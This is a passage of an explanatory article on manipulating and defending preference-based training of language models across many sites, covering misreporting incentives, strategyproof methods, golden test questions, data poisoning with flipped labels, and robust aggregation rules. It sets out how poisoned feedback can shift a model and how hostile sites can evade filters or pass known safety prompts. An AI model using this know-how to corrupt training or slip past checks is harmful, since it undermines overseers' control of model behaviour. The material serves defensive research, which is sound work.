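cᵢ = Σ d(Pⱼ, P*) − min Σ d(Pⱼ, p), summing over everyone except i,

where the minimum is over all possible results p. The charge is the extra distance that i's report imposes on the others. (The printed formula has Pᵢ in place of Pⱼ, apparently by mistake.)

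If the pools are at 60%, 30% and 30%, and d is the squared distance in percentage points, the result is the average, 40%. The first pool is 20 points from its own opinion, a loss of 400, and is charged 200 for moving the other two pools 10 points each, for a total of 600. If it reports 90%, the result moves to 50%. Its own loss falls to 100, but the charge rises to 800, for a total of 900. Honest reporting always minimises a pool's total, because that total is everyone's combined loss minus an amount the pool can't influence, and the server already minimises the combined loss of the reported opinions.

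This proof assumes that every pool trades distance against money at the same rate. If the first pool cares ten times as much about the result, its total cost is 4,200 if it reports honestly and 1,800 if it reports 90%. The mechanism also assumes that pools don't collude. If the two pools at 30% both report 15%, the result is 30%, and the total cost to each falls from 150 to 112.5.

Charging labellers is also a practical problem because they usually expect to be paid. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that an AI company could build it into labellers' pay. Their experiments don't test the mechanism.

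### What truthfulness costs

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for such methods that don't use payments, after first showing how existing methods fail to be strategyproof. In one of their examples, recast here in terms of detail and caution, the first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. A has the higher total benefit, 1 against 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike caution, their reports about caution cancel out, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

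In the worst case, one such labeller can reduce the total benefit almost to zero. But requiring a method to be strategyproof can also reduce the benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable benefit, or about 8% for twelve hospitals. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

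They therefore settle for a method that leaves only a small incentive to lie:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each labeller's pairs, with one weight per feature of the answer.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each labeller.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

With k labellers, d features and n pairs per labeller, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), if the pairs cover the possible policies well. The loss of quality is at most proportional to √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term shrinks only as more labellers join. With twelve hospitals and 15 features, that term is above 1 however many pairs each hospital has, so the bound is weak.

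The method also requires a policy that can adjust each feature independently. Suppose three pools give detail and caution weights of (10, 10), (4, 1) and (3, 0), so the medians are 4 and 1. If more detail means less caution, the policy may have to mix them in a ratio of 4 to 1. The first pool can then gain by reporting a detail weight of 3 instead of 10, which lowers the median to 3 and the ratio to 3 to 1, closer to the equal mix it wants. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much this matters in practice.

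Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, they study a *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random for each question and follows that person's choice. Lying can't benefit people and may hurt them, because their answer matters only when they are picked, and then it decides the outcome. They prove that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

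The paper also shows that ordinary RLHF works in much the same way if annotators always choose the answer they like better and the model chooses between answers in proportion to the votes. The A, B, C example differs because its policy always gives the top-scoring answer.

A random dictatorship doesn't account for how much people care. In the earlier Pell Grant example, always mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 1.2 units. Only 20% of users want it mentioned, so the lottery selects that answer 20% of the time, for an average gain of 0.24. In theory this loss has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (2,387 annotators). They attribute this to the absence of small groups with strong preferences opposed to a large, nearly indifferent majority. The absence of such groups is less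 certain in annotator pools chosen because they differ.

### Paying for careful work

Careless labelling is less dangerous than deliberate misreporting because random clicks weaken a preference without reversing it, but developers still pay for labels from which the model learns nothing. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes hiding test questions among the ordinary ones and paying a bonus to annotators who pass.

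Using more test questions measures effort more accurately, but annotators respond by doing just enough to pass. In the theory, the developer's loss relative to controlling effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the loss by a little more than half.

The test questions need clear answers and must look like the other questions. Liu and colleagues use the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident as test questions. On most of the six datasets, the model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of its most confident tenth of pairs. In an experiment with 90 annotators, those who got every test question right were more accurate on the other questions. The accuracy gap between those who passed and those who failed was wider than with conventional checks such as "Please select the first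 option". This shows that the test questions detect careless workers better than conventional checks do, but it does not show that a bonus makes workers careful.

For pools with unusual tastes, test questions with factual answers are safer than questions about taste. If the reward model learned from the majority, it may be confident about a matter of taste, and the bonus then pays people to agree with the majority.

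### How little poison can be enough

Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning as little as 0.5% of instruction-tuning data significantly changed a model's behaviour. That would be 500 examples in a dataset of 100,000. The experiment used instructions with responses, so the share needed to change a model's behaviour may differ for preference pairs. But one contractor among a dozen sites could easily supply far more than 0.5% of the feedback.

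*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses theoretically how many false pairs an attacker would need. The number depends on the existing data and on how far the attacker's goal is from the reference model. The results suggest that when that distance is large, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RLHF does.

### Filtering the updates

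The simplest defence is a *norm limit*. The server measures the length of each update and scales down any that exceed the limit. This stops one site from overwhelming the rest with a huge update, but a hostile site can still push the model in a harmful direction every round.

A *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value for each weight separately, and a *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. For n sites, of which up to f may be hostile, *Krum* adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total.

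The table shows these rules applied to a single weight at ten equal sites. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, and Krum is set to tolerate one hostile site.

| Rule | Nine sites send +1, one sends −100 | Six sites send +1, four send −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Norm limit of 2, then average | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | −0.125 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Krum | 1 | 1 |

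The trimmed mean, the median and Krum all exclude the single extreme site. In the last column, the median and Krum also exclude 40% of the sites.

Taking the median can even discard updates that don't conflict. If three hospitals each change a different one of three weights and leave the other two unchanged, the median change to every weight is zero, so the shared model learns nothing from them.

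### Voting between separately trained models

In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) found that medians, trimmed means and similar filters protected federated reinforcement learning poorly. A filter designed for that setting withstood earlier attacks, but not a new one they developed. Their defence assigns sites to separate groups using a scrambled version of each site's ID. Each group trains its own policy, and the policies vote on each action.

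One hostile site can corrupt at most its own group. If nine groups vote 7 to 2, two corrupted groups can narrow the vote to 5 to 4, but it takes three to change the result. For actions on a continuous scale, the method takes a central point of the proposed actions, and the attacker's effect on that point is bounded if there are fewer than half as many hostile sites as groups.

On three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, the ensemble under attack scored close to FedAvg without an attack, provided each group also used a robust filter. These tasks have an agreed goal, so the tests don't show how the ensemble handles honest disagreement. The guarantee also depends on the number of hostile sites, not their share. With nine groups, five hostile sites might take over the vote even if a thousand sites take part. If only a dozen hospitals took part, each group would have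 just one or two members.

### Making DPO less sensitive to flipped labels

A site can also defend itself against its own annotators. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, start from the fact that in a log-linear policy, reversing a label changes the pair's gradient by a fixed amount, which has size

s = β‖ψ(y⁺) − ψ(y⁻)‖,

where ψ lists an answer's features. If at most K labels may be false, their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest s before training. A softer version reduces those pairs' weight.

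Trim-K doesn't single out dissenting labels, because the score s is the same whichever answer won. But it removes the pairs whose answers differ most, which may be the most informative ones.

The proven protection from Trim-K is weak. Suppose a site has 1,000 pairs, up to 50 of which may be false. The 50 highest scores are all 0.1, and the next is 0.04. With ordinary DPO, an attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 50 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.005. The closed-form bound for Trim-K is 0.0091, because it also includes the honest information lost by trimming. Comparing the two formulas shows that the Trim-K bound is never smaller than the bound for ordinary DPO.

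The actual error can be well below the bound. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on three preference datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They report that Trim-K helps most when the false labels fall mainly on high-scoring pairs. The softer version keeps more honest data. These defences don't protect the server from a hostile site, because the site can choose not to run them.

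### The honest minority and the attacker

Filters such as the median and Krum work well when honest sites send similar updates. Jiang and colleagues point out that real disagreement breaks this assumption. They argue that a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation may send updates the server can't tell apart.

Suppose the labels from each of nine equal sites favour answer 1 in 80% of judgements, and the labels from a tenth favour it in 20%. The tenth may be a clinic with honestly different views, or its annotators may also prefer answer 1 in 80% of their judgements and someone has reversed every label. Either way, the site holds the same labels and sends the same update in every round. The correct pooled share is 74% if the clinic is honest and 80% if someone reversed the labels. A formula that uses only the updates gives the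 same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

Each aggregation rule therefore risks a different mistake, because averaging counts the tenth site's data while the median ignores it. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a similar limit for honest labels, where populations with very different preferences can produce identical comparison data.

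Jiang and colleagues suggest treating sites as honest if their preferences lie within a certain distance of a shared starting assumption. This gives the server a clear rule, but someone still has to choose the distance, and the server would treat a sincere community beyond it as an attacker.

### Bringing in outside information

The server needs information beyond the updates to tell the two cases apart. Jiang and colleagues propose several sources but have tested none of them, and they acknowledge that the technical checks make attacks harder without solving the problem.

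**Trusted anchor sites.** The server uses updates from a few known sites as anchors and rejects other updates that are too long or point in a very different direction. Suppose an update has ten equally large parts, one per topic. A clinic that agrees with the anchors on nine topics and opposes them on one has a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, so it would probably pass. An attacker who targets only one topic would have the same similarity and probably pass too. A community that disagrees about most topics would fail. Anchors therefore work best against crude, broad attacks, and whoever chooses the anchors decides how much dissent is acceptable.

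**Agreed safety prompts.** The server tests each site's model on prompts where everyone agrees on the safe behaviour. This can expose a site that trains its model to help with violence, without penalising one that prefers blunt medical advice. The test can't settle contested questions, and it can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, a test of 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance. The server should keep the prompts secret, because a hostile site could train its model to pass the ones it knows.

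**Identity and audits.** Requiring sites to be known institutions stops one attacker from joining as fifty sites to defeat a median or a vote. Tamper-evident logs can show what a site submitted, but not whether its annotators meant it. An auditor who visits can read a sample of pairs, ask annotators for their reasons and have them judge some pairs again. This is probably the best way to distinguish dissent from sabotage in a pool of a dozen hospitals, but it isn't feasible for a million phones.

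### When the server can't see individual updates

Most of these checks need each site's update, but secure aggregation gives the server only the sum. If nine sites send +1 and one sends −100, the server receives −91. It can't compute a median, run Krum, compare a site with the anchors or test that site's model. It can still test the combined model on safety prompts, but a failure doesn't show which site caused it. Recomputing the sum without a suspected site would expose that site's update, because the server could subtract the new sum from the old one.

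Norm limits are easier to reconcile with secrecy, because a site can in principle prove cryptographically that its update is within the limit without revealing it. Voting between groups also preserves secrecy if each group uses plain averaging. The server then sees each group's total but no individual update, and one hostile site can spoil only its own group's total. Larger groups hide each site's update better, but they leave fewer groups to vote, so it takes fewer hostile sites to change the result.
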